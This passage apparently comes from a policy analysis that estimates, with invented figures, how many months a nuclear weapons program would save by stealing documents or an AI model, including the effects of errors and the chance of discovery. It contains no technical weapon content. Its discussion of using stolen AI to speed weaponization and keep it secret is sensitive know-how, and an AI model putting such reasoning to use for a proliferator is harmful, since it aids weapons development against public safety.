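They are probably right that a government could find staff to run a stolen model. But Montgomery's doubt also applies to what happens after someone gets an answer. A manager has to decide whether to trust it, an engineer has to try it, and somebody has to admit when it fails. Libya could not organize a serious study of the papers it had bought, and the AMAD team used a worse process than the one its civil colleagues had, but neither problem came from a lack of access to technology.

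The same institutional weakness would also make stolen documents less useful, perhaps by a larger margin. A badly run program may leave an archive unread, whereas a few curious engineers can start asking a model questions on their first day. But a weak program would also be less likely to catch the model's errors. Montgomery's argument is a good reason to expect smaller gains from either theft, though it does not clearly show which would help more.

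### Two programs and several thefts

The formula in the first section shows how much these disagreements matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that one program needs six years to produce its material and three years for weaponization, while a second already has its material and needs two years for weaponization. Both need three months for final assembly. The first would have a weapon after 75 months and the second after 27.

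We assume at first that stolen documents cut weaponization time by a third and a stolen model cuts it by a sixth. The documents get the larger figure because the program can check them and use them with a public model. The table shows the months each theft would save in total, first under these assumptions and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| Assumption | First program: documents | First program: model | Second program: documents | Second program: model |
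|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| The model covers more archives and cuts weaponization by half | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Public AI has already cut weaponization by a quarter | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| The same few experts must do both branches in turn | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| The stolen item speeds up material production by the same fraction | 24 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| An attack adds three years to the material branch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

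The first program usually gains nothing, whichever item it steals and however good that item is. It saves time only if it is short of experts or if the stolen knowledge also covers production. Assuming that the knowledge covers production gives the largest saving in the table, two years, but this is generous because knowledge cannot cut the time needed for construction and equipment by a third.

The choice between documents and a model matters for the second program, where the better option depends entirely on how much each one shortens the work. No experiment has measured this. The last row resembles Iran's position if it has no working enrichment plant. If an attack puts the material out of reach for three years, neither theft helps until the material branch is again the shorter one.

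Mistakes could cancel the model's smaller saving. Suppose an unnoticed error leads the second program into a failed six-month attempt. If the model has a one-in-three chance of causing such an error, the expected loss is two months, half of the four it saves. If the chance is two in three, the model saves no time on average. Documents also contain errors, but they are easier to check.

The first program might still want to steal the model or the documents to help keep its work secret, even though neither would give it a weapon sooner. It can time weaponization to finish when its material is ready, so a shorter job can start later and leaves fewer months in which a spy might notice it. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent in each month of weapon work, the program has a 70 percent chance of keeping three years of work secret. The model would shorten the work to 30 months and raise the chance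 to 74 percent, while the documents would shorten it to two years and raise the chance to 79 percent.
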